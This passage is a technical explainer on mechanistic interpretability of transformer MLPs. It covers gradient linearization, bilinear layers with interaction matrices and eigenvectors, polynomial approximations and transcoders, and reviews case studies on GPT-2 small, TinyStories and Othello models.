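Before they turned to transcoders, the same three researchers and a fourth colleague tried to get around the problem in a two-week project in early 2024. Their idea was to linearize the MLP, that is, to replace it with its gradient at one input, and to use the weights for everything else. The gradient of the feature's pre-activation with respect to the MLP's input is a vector in the residual stream:

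r = sum over all neurons n of (e_i·w_n)·σ′(u_n·x)·u_n

If the MLP were linear, r would be the same for every input and r·x would equal a_i exactly. But in the two-neuron example, r is (1, 1) when the input is (1, 2), (0, 2) when it is (2, 0), and (−1, 1) when it is (0.5, 0). The first and last of these r vectors are perpendicular.

Once they had r, they could treat it like any other direction that a component reads from the stream:

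1. They de-embedded it, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. For each attention head, they carried r back through the output-value matrix and de-embedded the result. This gives the tokens that would raise the feature if the head attended to them. They examined separately whether it would attend to them.
3. They took the dot product of r with the decoder vector of every feature in an earlier MLP's SAE. They called these numbers "SAE virtual weights".
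4. For paths through an earlier MLP, they linearized that MLP as well, and expected the errors to compound.

Only the gradient requires running text through the model. A single matrix multiplication then scores the entire vocabulary (48,262 tokens in the models studied), whereas testing the tokens by intervention would take a separate run for each. This speed matters most in large models.

### What linearization found

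The team applied the method to four features of a one-layer model and one feature of a two-layer model, and reported every case study they started. The one-layer model's SAE was trained on neuron activations and the two-layer model's SAEs on MLP outputs. Each SAE had 16,384 features.

One feature in the one-layer model is active on an opening parenthesis followed by a quotation mark, usually in code. De-embedding ranked that token first, as expected, but it also gave a high score to the Hindi character ह. When the researchers put this character in a prompt, the feature did activate, though less strongly. Nothing in the passages where the feature is most active had suggested this. Similar embeddings don't seem to explain it, because other tokens are closer to the parenthesis token and do not activate the feature. The researchers could not tell whether the feature has two meanings in the model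 or whether the SAE had failed to separate them.

Another feature activates on "is" in theological and political passages. Forms of "to be" scored highest among single tokens. One attention head supplied the context, and its top tokens included "mythology", "soul", "existential" and "Divine". The researchers suggest that many features for a word in a certain context could work this way, with the token's own embedding supplying the word and a few heads supplying the context.

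A third feature, for the phrase "it is", gave mixed results. The top tokens for one head looked like noise, but some of them, such as the fragments "stitial" and " undes", do affect the feature. Its activation was 1.39 on "then it is", 1.52 on "stitial it is" and 1.63 on " undes it is". The method missed the feature's response to punctuation before the phrase, which the examples had shown. A period in front of "It is" raised the activation from 1.82 to 1.90, yet the period ranked only 9,097th for that head.

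The feature in the two-layer model is the only one of the five from an MLP-output SAE. It comes from the second MLP and activates on the quotation mark that opens a value in a Python dictionary, as in `{'name': '`. De-embedding worked poorly. The ten highest tokens made no sense, and the quotation mark ranked 159th. Averaging the gradient over the 100 examples where the feature is most active raised it only to 87th. The path through the first MLP gave more sensible results. Its top tokens introduce a value in another notation, such as an equals sign followed by a quotation mark, but the expected token still ranked only 102nd.

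The SAE virtual weights for this second-layer feature were the first evidence that connections between SAE features in different layers are dense. The researchers had hoped that a handful of first-layer features would explain the feature, but 512 had weights more than two standard deviations above the mean. The one with the largest weight was active on almost the same text as the second-layer feature, but often at quite different strengths. The others they inspected were harder to interpret.

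If the weights followed a bell curve, about 370 of the 16,384 would lie as far above the mean as these 512 do, so the count shows only that the upper tail is somewhat heavier than usual. Most of the 512 features would also be inactive on any given token. The stronger evidence for dense connections is that no small group stood clearly apart from the rest. The researchers suggested that the model's own connections might be dense, or that the SAE training might have produced features that connect densely. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) supports the second explanation, at least in part. In the Pythia models, the connections between ordinary SAEs placed before and after an MLP were also dense, but they became much sparser when the SAEs were trained for sparse connections.

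### How accurate is the gradient?

Linearization would come close to giving weight-based connections if r hardly changed from one input to another. The team tested this for the Python feature on 48 examples that ranged from its lowest pre-activations to its highest. They computed r on each example and compared every pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones:

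| Examples compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Highest 24 with each other | 0.70 |
| Lowest 24 with each other | 0.31 |
| Highest 24 with lowest 24 | 0.11 |

The similarity rises abruptly at about the point where the feature becomes active. The researchers suggest that the inputs that activate a feature lie close together, in a region where the MLP behaves in much the same way. If so, averaging r over many such inputs could give one vector per feature. But a similarity of 0.70 is still an angle of about 45 degrees, and only 119 of the top 200 tokens from a single example were also in the top 200 from the averaged vector.

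They then tested the predictions by adding the decoder vector of each first-layer feature, one at a time, to the stream before the second MLP and comparing the change in the Python feature with the SAE virtual weight between the two features. The weights predicted the changes well on a prompt where the Python feature was highly active, but not on a similar prompt where it was inactive. So the vector r can help explain how strongly an active feature responds, but it poorly predicts what would activate the feature.

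Linearizing the MLP failed most clearly on a feature for 't, the end of words such as "doesn't". The linearized MLP suggested that attention hardly mattered. In one example, attention to all the preceding text, except the marker that opens it, contributed only 0.34 to the feature. But when the researchers replaced the attention output with one from a prompt where the feature was inactive, the feature's pre-activation changed by 1.12. They concluded that linearization had been misleading. A possible reason, which they hadn't established, is that the gradient describes small changes, while replacing the whole attention output is a large change that can turn many neurons on or off.

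For the same feature, r predicted whether the pre-activation would rise more reliably than how much it would rise. Adding r to the MLP's input on five other tokens raised the pre-activation every time. But the increase was 2.9 on "testing", where the feature had been far from active, and 6.1 on "dont", where it was already active.

A change can also have the predicted effect at first and then the opposite one. In the two-layer model, the token "VERY" had a high score for the Python feature. The team gradually replaced the embedding of the quotation mark with that of "VERY" along the direct path to the second MLP. The feature's pre-activation rose, then leveled off and fell. They point out that the model never receives an embedding halfway between two tokens, so a slope measured at one token may be a poor predictor of the effect of replacing that token with another.

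Later work is more favorable to using gradients to describe what an MLP does on a single input. Farnik and colleagues placed one SAE before an MLP in Pythia-410M and another after it, then varied the activation of one input feature while holding the others fixed. Most output features responded nearly linearly. They also lowered the input feature's activation by 1, a large step given a median of 2.5, and the gradient predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million pairs of input and output features. But they had trained these SAEs to have sparse connections, and the proportion of nearly linear responses was noticeably lower for ordinary SAEs. The training also pushes most gradients towards zero, and a pair with no connection counts as a correct prediction if the output doesn't change. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports a related test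 on whole transformer layers, where the gradient was off by about 5% for small perturbations.

These findings are consistent with the earlier ones. Farnik and colleagues sampled pairs of features that were both active, and linearization had also worked in that case in the two-layer model. A relationship can also be linear around each input but have a different slope from one input to the next. In the two-neuron example, a is exactly linear in x₁ over a range around each of the three points, with a different slope at each.

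### Normalization and the gradient

The vector r also depends on how one treats the layer normalization before the MLP. The team compared holding its divisor constant with differentiating through it along with the MLP.

The choice between freezing normalization and differentiating through it made a large difference. For the 't feature, the cosine similarity between r at "doesn't" and r at "testing" in the same position was 0.77 with frozen normalization and 0.32 with differentiation. For "dont", it was 0.96 and 0.82. This is probably because normalization removes the length of the stream. Making the stream longer without changing its direction has no effect on the output, so the gradient in that direction is zero, and differentiating removes whatever part of r is parallel to the stream. In a small model, one token's representation can make up much of the stream, so the removed part may be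 most of what the feature responds to.

The researchers recommend freezing, but their ablation tests give it mixed support. They removed model components one by one and checked whether the effects on each feature matched the contributions calculated from r. Freezing did somewhat better for the Python feature and for "is" in theological passages, while differentiating did better for the 't feature. For "it is", the contributions matched the ablations well with differentiation and not at all with freezing. A readable token list is therefore weak evidence that a linearization is accurate, because for "it is" freezing had produced the sensible list, with "is" at the top, while differentiation had produced mostly unreadable tokens.

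### Holding the gates fixed

He and colleagues developed a closely related method at about the same time for their Othello model, where the SAEs are on MLP outputs. They start from activation functions that one can write as the neuron's input times a gate, which include ReLU and its common smooth relatives. The gate is the ratio m_n(x) from Sharkey's argument. They hold it fixed at its value on the input, and credit feature j with

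f_j · sum over all neurons n of (e_i·w_n)·m_n(x)·(u_n·d_j)

For ReLU, this equals the feature's activation times the gradient. For smooth activation functions it differs slightly, and has the advantage that the contributions, including those of the bias terms, add up exactly to the MLP's contribution to the later feature's pre-activation.

The method was tested on 180 strongly active features. For each, the method's five largest contributors were compared with the five found by patching. The average overlap, measured as shared features divided by all features on either list, was 0.68. Two lists of five that share four features have an overlap of 0.67, so the methods typically agreed on about four out of five.

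He and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the gates makes the method systematically miss one kind of effect. An earlier feature can raise a later one by turning off a neuron that would have lowered it. That neuron's gate is then zero, so the method doesn't count this effect. In the two-neuron example at (1, 2), x₂ keeps the second neuron off. With fixed gates, x₂ contributes 2, but removing x₂ would lower a by 3, from 2 to −1. The method misses the remaining 1, which comes from the second neuron.

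Logical operations also make it hard to attribute a feature to its causes. Suppose a neuron implements "p or q" as 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q). When p and q are both 1, the neuron is off and the output is attributed entirely to the constant 1. Removing only p or only q doesn't change the output, so patching one feature at a time also fails to find the cause. He et al. suspect that a neuron of this kind explains a feature whose main contributors appeared to be bias terms. They also found a feature for a flipped piece, whose three largest contributors correspond to three consecutive moves along one line of the board. They conclude that the MLP requires all three at once. This is plausible because the rules of Othello require all three, but the list of contributions would look the same if the MLP simply added them up.

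A sum that is exact on one input also gives no information about the next. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for any input sequence, one can write an entire language model, or any attention layer or MLP inside it, as a linear map that reproduces its output exactly. But each map is exact only at the input it was computed for. He et al. say that the circuits in their study hold for particular inputs and are not a universal account of the model.

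### How much of the result comes from the weights?

Linearization takes two of the three factors in each neuron's contribution to a connection from the weights. The third, the slope σ′, comes from running a prompt. The case studies describe the gradient itself as activation-based, but the overall method as largely weight-based and largely independent of the input. That description is fair for a feature whose gradients are similar across the inputs that activate it, because one can average those gradients once and reuse the result to score every token and every earlier feature.

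This method gives a connection strength that holds on average while the later feature is active. Computing it requires text that activates the later feature, so the method can't be used on a feature whose triggers are unknown. It also can't reliably show what would activate an inactive feature, because the gradients in the inactive state point in almost unrelated directions. If a feature has two kinds of trigger that work through different neurons, as Polish and English surnames might, the average will blend them.

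The researchers called the technique useful but limited, and were unsure how well it would work on larger models. In their later paper, Dunefsky and colleagues go further and state that SAEs cannot reveal an MLP's general behavior across all inputs. The weights do determine that behavior, and if a feature depends on only a few neurons, one can work through the cases. A dense feature has too many cases for this. Getting a connection strength between two features that holds for every input requires a different function between them, which means either building the model with another kind of MLP or training a transcoder to stand in for the existing one.

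## Can an MLP be designed so that its weights give the connections exactly?

A bilinear MLP has this property, with the qualification that its weights connect pairs of earlier features to a later one, and not single features. It is a gated MLP without the activation function σ:

MLP(x) = W_out·((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Neuron n has two input vectors, p_n (a row of W) and q_n (a row of V), and its activation is the product (p_n·x)·(q_n·x). Sharkey proposed such layers for interpretability because the factor m(x) is Wx, a linear function of the input that splits into virtual weights. In a ReLU layer, m(x) can be found only by running the layer. The proposed layer is still nonlinear, but its output is a sum of products of two inputs each, and the weights determine the coefficient of every product.

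### The interaction matrix

Take feature i of an SAE on the MLP's output, and again leave out biases and normalization. With w_n as the output vector of neuron n, the feature's pre-activation is

a_i = e_i·MLP(x) = sum over all neurons n of (e_i·w_n)·(p_n·x)·(q_n·x)

Since (p_n·x)·(q_n·x) equals xᵀ(p_n q_nᵀ)x, one can collect all the neurons into a single matrix:

a_i = xᵀQ_i x, where Q_i = sum over all neurons n of (e_i·w_n)·p_n q_nᵀ

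*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) calls Q_i an interaction matrix. It has one row and one column for each dimension of the residual stream, however many neurons the feature depends on. Dense combinations of neurons, the main obstacle in ordinary MLPs, therefore cause no extra difficulty here.

The entry in row 1, column 2 and the entry in row 2, column 1 both multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum affects the output. Replacing Q_i with (Q_i + Q_iᵀ)/2 makes the two entries equal and leaves every output unchanged. From here on, Q_i means this symmetric version.

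To get connections between features, one replaces x with its reconstruction by an SAE on the MLP's input, f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + …, which gives

a_i ≈ sum over all pairs j, k of f_j·f_k·(d_jᵀQ_i d_k)

The last bracket is the counterpart of a virtual weight, and it depends only on the parameters, not on the input. When j and k are the same feature, it gives that feature's effect on its own, which grows with the square of its activation. The SAE's decoder bias acts as an extra feature that is always on. If the MLP has its own biases, appending a constant 1 to x accounts for them, because products with that constant supply the linear terms.

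Normalization is no more of a problem than before. Dividing x by s divides every product by s², which doesn't change the signs or ranking of the contributions at any one token.

A single number still can't describe the connection from feature j to feature i, because the effect of j depends on which other features are active. The slope of a_i in f_j is twice the sum over k of f_k·(d_jᵀQ_i d_k). This slope is linear in the activations, so the weights give it for all inputs, whereas the gradient of a ReLU layer has to be computed on a particular prompt. However, there are more terms to list, since 2,048 input features form about 2.1 million distinct pairs for each output feature. Only 465 of those pairs contribute on a token where 30 features are active.

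Sharkey applied the same algebra to a one-layer transformer, where x is the token's embedding plus the outputs of the attention heads. With the attention patterns fixed, the MLP's output splits into products of the embedding with itself, the embedding with a head's output, and two heads' outputs. A feature for a word in a certain context, such as "is" in theological passages, could appear as a product of an embedding and a head's output.

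### An AND gate and its eigenvectors

Suppose there are only two input features, with activations x₁ and x₂, and Q has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two entries. Then xᵀQx = x₁x₂. If each activation is either 0 or 1, this is an AND gate. The zeros on the diagonal show that neither feature has any effect alone.

A large interaction matrix is harder to read, and Pearce and colleagues simplify it by eigendecomposition. An eigenvector of Q is a direction v that Q only rescales, so that Qv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and taking each at length one gives

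xᵀQx = λ₁·(v₁·x)² + λ₂·(v₂·x)² + …

No term mixes two eigenvectors, so one can examine each separately. For the AND gate, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue +½ and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue −½:

x₁x₂ = ¼·(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼·(x₁ − x₂)²

| (x₁, x₂) | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One feature alone activates both eigenvectors equally, and the two terms cancel. With both features on, only the positive term remains.

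A single bilinear neuron has at most two eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. If p and q have the same length, these point along q + p and q − p. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that gated neurons in Gemma respond to these same two directions. A feature that depends on many neurons can have as many eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues as the residual stream has dimensions. Keeping only the k eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the closest rank-k approximation to Q.

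Pearce and colleagues checked the method on a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. A classifier labels an image of a digit "true" if it resembles a hidden target image or its negative. They trained a bilinear model on the task and decomposed its weights without using any images. One eigenvalue was 0.19 and the others were at most 0.04 in absolute value, and the leading eigenvector computed the similarity to the target. The task suits the method unusually well, since a squared dot product is the same for an image and its negative.

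### A negation circuit in a small language model

Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. They then trained TopK SAEs on the inputs and outputs of its MLPs. Each SAE had 2,048 features, with 30 active per token.

Two output features in layer 4 are active on negations such as "not" and "never". One promotes words like "good", "safe" and "nice", as in "it was not safe", and the other promotes words like "bad", "hurt" and "sad". Their decoder vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

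The interaction matrix of the "not-good" feature looks like the AND gate. Input features that promote negative words have strong positive interactions with features for negation, and there is almost no interaction within either group. When a story has turned to something dangerous or sad, the residual stream already promotes a negative word. A "not" at that point activates the not-good feature, which pushes the prediction towards a positive word. An input feature that promotes positive words interacts negatively with the negation features.

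Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, nearly equal and opposite as in the AND gate. An approximation using only their two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation on tokens where the feature is active (about 44% of the variance), and 0.76 when the activation is large. The full matrix would reproduce the feature's pre-activation exactly, so the remainder must come from the 510 smaller eigenvalues. The AND gate is therefore the main part of the computation at high activations but leaves out much of the detail. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows what one can find in a bilinear model but not how typical such circuits are.

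### How many eigenvectors does a feature need?

Their broader test covers all the output features of one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, in each of three models. These are the TinyStories model and two larger models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. When one eigenvector is used to approximate each feature, the approximation's average correlation with the true activation is about 0.65, and it rises steadily as more are added. With two, most features have a correlation above 0.75. If this holds generally, one could understand much of what drives a typical feature from two directions in the MLP's input.

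These correlations again cover only the tokens where the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues report that they are generally lower elsewhere, where noise dominates. The results therefore show that a few eigenvectors help explain how strongly an active feature responds, but not that they predict when it becomes active, which was also the weak point of linearization. A feature's interaction matrix gives its pre-activation, but a TopK SAE activates the feature only if that value is among the 30 largest, which depends on the other features' matrices too.

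The outcome also depends on how long one trains the SAE. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same MLP output in their largest model, each for twice as long as the last:

| Relative training time | Normalized reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation, two eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
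| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The two usual measures of SAE quality barely change, while the correlation more than triples and is still rising at the end. The model's weights are the same in every row, so whether a feature has a simple explanation in those weights depends partly on the SAE. An SAE that looks finished by the usual measures can make the MLP seem much more complicated than it is.

### Are the eigenvectors interpretable?

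The decomposition is exact for any output direction, but it needs a direction to start from, and in a deep model this comes from an SAE trained on data. Pearce and colleagues also describe a variant that extracts the most important output directions from the weights themselves. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the leading direction separated digits with a strong vertical stroke, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a strong horizontal stroke, such as 5. The researchers did not find the results clearer than those from the ten digit classes.

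An eigenvector can also represent more than one pattern. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of the work, point out that squaring the dot product erases its sign, so one eigenvector can respond to two opposite patterns. In their digit classifier, the two halves of an eigenvector for the digit 1 represented strokes with different slopes. They expect the problem to be worse in language models, where most features are absent from most text. They illustrate this with a set of images in which each digit occupies only one quadrant. An eigenvector could then combine four unrelated patterns, one per quadrant, because no image would contain two of them. The eigenvectors of one feature must also be perpendicular to each other, but the input features that matter to it need not be.

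Exact algebra has not yet made these models easy to understand. Logan Riggs, who works on transformers built entirely from such layers, writes in *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models* (2026) that he cannot yet interpret one the size of GPT-2 small, and that even toy tasks remain very hard. The field is also small, and the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only three substantive works on interpretability, including Pearce and colleagues' study of bilinear MLPs.

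### Beyond one layer

In principle, one can repeat the decomposition for the previous MLP by treating each eigenvector as one of that MLP's output directions. With 512 dimensions, one feature has up to 512 eigenvectors in its own layer and up to 262,144 in the layer before. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg conclude that repeating the decomposition is unlikely to be useful for realistic models, which also have attention between the MLPs.

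Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid the growing tree by decomposing a stack of bilinear layers jointly. They ask which directions at each depth matter to the final output, given all the other layers. In a three-layer classifier of house-number photographs, they could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. Interactions with the constant input made up about 90% of the first two layers, so those layers were close to linear. Analyzing each layer separately missed this structure. By one measure of effective dimension, it needed 83 to 229 dimensions at each depth, while the joint analysis needed 2 to 13. A direction can look important within one layer and still make little difference to the output. However, these were image models without attention.

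Standard attention is not a polynomial either, because it uses a softmax to turn scores into attention weights. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) omit the softmax and multiply two attention patterns together. The whole transformer is then a single polynomial, and they can compute how similar two such models are from their weights.

One of their tests, on a one-layer image classifier, shows the value of a measure that doesn't depend on inputs. They trained the classifier to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9, then measured how sharply the similarity between versions of the model dropped when training introduced this backdoor. Comparing outputs on normal images gave a drop of only 0.09. The weight-based measure gave 0.24, and 0.43 when restricted to the output for 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62,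 but this requires knowing about the diamond in advance. The weight-based method needs an earlier version of the model for comparison, and the experiments give more evidence about whether the model changed than about which parts caused the change.

### The cost of switching

Pearce and colleagues compared activation functions in a six-layer TinyStories model. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear version and 1.321 for SwiGLU, the gated MLP in most current open models. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training. But the bilinear layer is faster to compute, and after equal training time the losses differed by only 0.001.

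Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained models of about 500 million parameters and found that bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed practically equally. When he replaced the attention as well, the model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. In smaller models, about the size of GPT-2 small, his polynomial variants did much worse. He suspects this is because others had tuned the training setup for standard attention at that size. In Dooms and colleagues' image classifiers, the bilinear versions were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the ReLU ones.

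The penalty therefore looks small, but nobody has shown this at the scale of leading models. Riggs lists DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 among the models that use SwiGLU, and one would have to convert these to analyze them exactly. SwiGLU's activation function, z·sigmoid(βz), becomes linear as β goes to zero. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while they continued to train it. After 400 million tokens, compared with 3 trillion in the original training, the loss was 2.217, versus 2.168 for a copy that they trained further without changing β. The converted model is slightly worse but can be analyzed exactly, though its circuits may differ from those of the original.

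In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) try a compromise gate that grows more slowly for large inputs. A small TinyStories model with this gate reached a loss of 1.902, compared with 1.907 for the bilinear layer and 1.904 for SwiGLU. These differences are too small to say much about which is better. In image classifiers, the leading eigenvectors of a layer with this gate closely matched those of a bilinear layer, but they no longer describe the modified layer exactly.

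### Approximating an ordinary MLP

One can also keep the model unchanged and approximate its MLP with a quadratic function. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the best-fitting polynomial from the weights, assuming the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. The slope of the best linear fit is the MLP's average slope over that distribution.

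The two-neuron example, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how much the assumption matters. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the first neuron is on 24% of the time and the second 50%, so the average slope in x₁ is −0.26. If both means are 2 instead, the first neuron is on 98% of the time and the average slope is +0.48, so the connection changes sign even though the weights are the same.

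In a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits, Belrose and Rigg found that the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs on artificial inputs drawn from a mixture that imitates the digits. They also tested the linear fit on the original network with real images. Removing the four most important input directions, out of 784, brought accuracy below 50%, so the approximation captures something the network relies on.

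Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work, which faces two obstacles. First, the general quadratic formula already took too much computation for 784-pixel images, so they used a simpler version and then adjusted the result by training on samples. Second, handwritten digits fit a mixture of normal distributions unusually well, and a language model's activations may not. Where this assumption is too restrictive, they recommend fine-tuning the polynomial on samples from the real distribution, which makes the result depend on data again.

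## What changes if the MLP is replaced by a sparse substitute?

A transcoder is a wide network with few active features that takes an MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

f_i = ReLU(e_i·x + b_i)

TC(x) = b_dec + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + …

Training minimizes

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ·‖f‖₁

A transcoder has the same target and sparsity penalty as an SAE on the MLP's output, but it computes its features from the MLP's input instead of the output. Its encoder vectors are therefore directions in the residual stream, and their dot products with earlier decoder vectors no longer skip the MLP's computation. Others had proposed transcoders before, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to explore them in detail.

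A transcoder is easier to analyze than the original MLP, even though it is itself an MLP with a nonlinearity. Ge and colleagues, who developed the method in parallel, say this is because sparsity makes its hidden units interpretable. A transcoder feature applies a single threshold to the sum of all its inputs, whereas a feature on the MLP's output is a sum over many neurons, each with its own threshold.

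In the two-neuron example, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a transcoder could represent the MLP with one feature per neuron. The connection from x₁ to each feature is then +1 on every input, and the features' output weights to a are +1 and −1. The connection from x₁ to a still has no single value, because each path contributes only when its feature is active. But if the features are interpretable and few are active at once, one can list the paths and say when each applies.

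### A connection strength that does not depend on the input

Take feature i of a transcoder in a later layer. Apart from its bias, its pre-activation is e_i·x, and x is the sum of everything that earlier sublayers wrote to the stream. Putting a transcoder in place of one of the earlier MLPs gives

e_i·(MLP output) ≈ e_i·b_dec + f_1·(d_1·e_i) + f_2·(d_2·e_i) + …

Feature j of the earlier transcoder therefore contributes

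f_j·(d_j·e_i)

The first factor changes with the prompt, but the second depends only on the weights of the two transcoders, so it is the same for every prompt. With an SAE on the later MLP's output, the connection itself contained the slope σ′ of every neuron, which varies with the prompt.

Ge and colleagues call this property of transcoders "edge invariance". If a feature's main contributor is active on a new prompt, the feature will probably be active there too, unless other features with negative weights are also active. Dunefsky and colleagues could now check the weights to see whether English surnames drive the same later feature as Polish ones. For a surname feature in the seventh MLP of GPT-2 small, the first-MLP features with the strongest weight-based connections included one for Eastern European surnames and another for English ones.

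Two approximations remain. The transcoder's output only approximates the MLP's, as the ≈ sign indicates. Dunefsky and colleagues also treat layer normalization as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate on each prompt from the length of the residual stream vector before and after normalization.

### Through attention heads

An earlier feature can also contribute from another token, through an attention head. Its contribution is still its activation times the attention weight times a fixed number, which is now e_i·W_OV·d_j.

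Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention pattern as given, so their method shows what information a head moves between positions but not why it attends where it does. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which applies transcoders to image generators, points out that connections through MLPs alone are the same for every prompt, while those that pass through attention are specific to the prompt whose attention pattern was frozen.

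### Searching for the important paths

To find what made a feature active on a prompt, Dunefsky and colleagues use a greedy search:

1. Run the prompt, store all activations, and start with the feature's encoder vector as the reading vector.
2. Score every possible source: each earlier transcoder feature at the same token, each earlier attention head at each token it can read from, and the token's own embedding.
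3. Keep the N sources with the largest contributions and give each a new reading vector. For a transcoder feature, this is its encoder vector multiplied by its virtual weight. For a head, it is the old reading vector carried back through W_OV and multiplied by the attention weight.
4. Repeat for a chosen number of steps, keeping the N best paths each time, then merge the paths into one graph without counting shared segments twice.

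The scores equal activations multiplied by gradients, with the advantage that each score splits into activations, attention weights and fixed connections. A greedy search can drop a source that matters through many weak paths.

Ge and colleagues instead search for circuits with a single backward pass. Their method, Hierarchical Attribution, stops the gradient at any node whose contribution falls below a threshold, so a discarded node doesn't add to the attribution of earlier nodes. On 20 prompts that require choosing between two names, it recovered more of the model's output than ordinary attribution did with the same number of nodes.

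### Interpreting features without seeing the text

A researcher who has already read the passages that activate a feature may look only for circuits that fit them. Dunefsky and colleagues guarded against this with nine blind case studies of randomly chosen features from the ninth MLP of GPT-2 small. They could compute activations and circuits on a prompt, and any weight-based quantity, but could not see the prompt's tokens until they had settled on an interpretation.

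One feature was strongly active on token 37 of an unseen prompt. The search found these contributors:

- At token 37 itself, two first-MLP features had semicolons as their top de-embedded tokens.
- At token 36, a feature's top tokens were years such as 1973 and 1966.
- At token 35, there was the surname feature described above.
- At token 31, a feature's top token was an opening parenthesis.

In a second prompt, the researchers also found a feature for words such as "Accessed" and "Springer". They guessed that the feature they were studying activates on semicolons in academic citations, and the first prompt turned out to contain "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

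By their own grading, five of the nine studies succeeded, two mostly succeeded and two failed. In one success, they correctly concluded that a feature is largely uninterpretable. In one failure, they guessed that a feature is for biology as a subject of study, but it also activates on chemistry, psychology and economics. In the other, they guessed that a feature is for phrases such as "with a total estimated", which matched many of the strongest examples but not the weaker ones. Both guesses were too narrow, which is a risk when a prompt is used to choose which connections to examine.

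The studies were therefore not purely weight-based. In seven of them, the researchers also did not let themselves see which first-MLP features were active, because those features often reveal the tokens. They could still look up the strongest weight-based connections to such features. This was enough for them to identify a feature for "though" and "although" at the start of a clause, and another for reports of what someone said in an interview.

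The studies also found errors in the transcoders. One feature had an activation of 19.97 on "He was caught" but only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, so the feature lost much of this distinction. The citation feature kept its pattern, but its activation fell from about 12 in the original model to about 5 with the transcoders in place.

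### The greater-than circuit

Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to predict a number greater than 37. Earlier work traced this to the eleventh of the model's twelve MLPs and analyzed that MLP neuron by neuron. Dunefsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with a transcoder, using all 100 prompts of this form, each with a different year.

The researchers selected the features whose activations varied most across these prompts. The search on a single prompt had shown that one attention head in the previous layer carries information about the starting year, so they computed e_i·W_OV·d_j for this head and every feature j of the first MLP. The top de-embedded tokens of the most strongly connected features included two-digit numbers. This is good evidence for the weight-based method, because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers,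 and the calculation uses nothing from the prompts except the choice of head and features. Each of the main features responds to years in a certain range and, according to its logit weights, promotes the years after them.

To test how compact this description is, the researchers kept only the k features with the most variable activations, set the rest to zero and measured the total probability the model assigned to later years minus the total for earlier or equal ones. They did the same with neurons. With fewer than 24 units kept, the transcoder features performed better than the neurons. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers added the 24th feature, which promotes all the years about equally, and recovered when they removed it. Even without that feature, the transcoder did not reach the original model's performance.

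A few features capture most of the behavior, but features with high variance on the task did not necessarily help with it.

### Other circuits in GPT-2 small

Ge and colleagues combined transcoders on the MLPs with SAEs on the embedding and the attention outputs. With attention fixed, this makes every connection between active features linear. They used this linearity to trace local circuits, which explain one feature, and global circuits, which explain the model's output. The bracket feature described earlier was an example of a local circuit.

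Another feature helps the model repeat a sequence it has already seen. In a sentence containing "WebM" twice, the feature is active on the second "Web" and promotes "M". A single first-MLP feature for the letter M, active at the first "WebM", supplied 35% of that activation. Seven related features supplied another 33%, and most of this passed through one attention head.

To explain why that head attends to the first "M", the researchers then split its attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The main pairs combined a feature for "Web" at the current token with a feature for "the previous token was 'Web'" at the earlier token. This partly explains the attention instead of taking it as given, but the calculation still uses activations from one prompt.

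Their global example was the sentence about Mary and John described earlier. The circuit they found closely matched the one earlier work had found among attention heads. It also revealed small differences in mechanism when the two names at the start were swapped, which the earlier work had not distinguished.

### Are transcoders as good as SAEs?

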